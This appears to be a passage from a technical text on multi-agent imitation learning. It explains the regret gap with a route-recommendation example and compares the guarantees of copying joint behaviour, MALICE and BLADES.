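In Cui and Du's game, the log lacks a payoff, which is information about the environment. A log can also lack information about how the other agents would respond to a deviation. In *Multi-Agent Imitation Learning*, Tang, Fang and colleagues (2024) study a program that learns from an expert how to recommend actions to a group, as a navigation app recommends routes to drivers.

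They distinguish two goals. The first is that everyone should do as well under the program as under the expert if they all follow the recommendations. The second concerns regret, the most that any agent could gain by ignoring its recommendations while the others follow theirs:

R(σ) = max over i and φ of [J_i(σ, φ) − J_i(σ)].

J_i(σ) is agent i's expected total reward when everyone follows the recommendations σ, and J_i(σ, φ) is its reward when it alone deviates from them according to φ. The regret gap is the program's regret minus the expert's.

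Tang and colleagues prove that a program can match the expert exactly in every situation the expert's group reaches and still have a regret gap that grows in proportion to the length of the task. Suppose that every driver earns 0 by staying on the main road. If one driver took a side road, the expert would redirect the others so that this driver still earned 0. Nobody took the side road, so the log contains no record of how the expert would respond. If the program's recommendations instead let that driver earn 1 per step for 99 steps, the program's regret is 99, while the expert's is 0. *Matching Multiple Experts* (2026) similarly concludes that even an exact match gives a useful guarantee only if the recordings cover every state.

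*Learning Equilibria from Data* (2025) reports that learning an equilibrium from recordings alone requires the recordings to cover deviations from it, even if the learner knows the transition model. In a factored simulator, a perfect T̂ would predict where the side road leads and what each joint action there would do, but π̂ would have no data on which of those actions the other drivers would choose.

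Tang and colleagues give guarantees for three methods, shown here without constant factors. H is the number of steps, ε is the imitation error, and u is an upper bound on how much one step of deviation can change an agent's later reward. β is the smallest share of time that the expert's group spends in any state.

| Method | Requirement | Bound on the regret gap |
|---|---|---|
| Copying the joint behaviour | The expert's group visits every state | εuH/β |
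| MALICE | The expert's group visits every state | εuH |
| BLADES | The expert can answer questions | εuH |

If the rarest state takes up a thousandth of the time, the bound for copying is a thousand times as large as the others for the same ε. MALICE avoids this factor by giving more weight to recorded states that a deviation would make common. However, its ε is the error after this reweighting, so making it small may require much more data. Tang and colleagues present both algorithms as theory and leave practical versions to future work.

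BLADES generates the situations that follow each possible deviation and queries the expert for its recommendation in each one. For the two robots, an engineer could make Robot 1 wait and record how Robot 2's original software responds over the next few steps. Like AORPO, BLADES works only with agents that can respond to invented situations.
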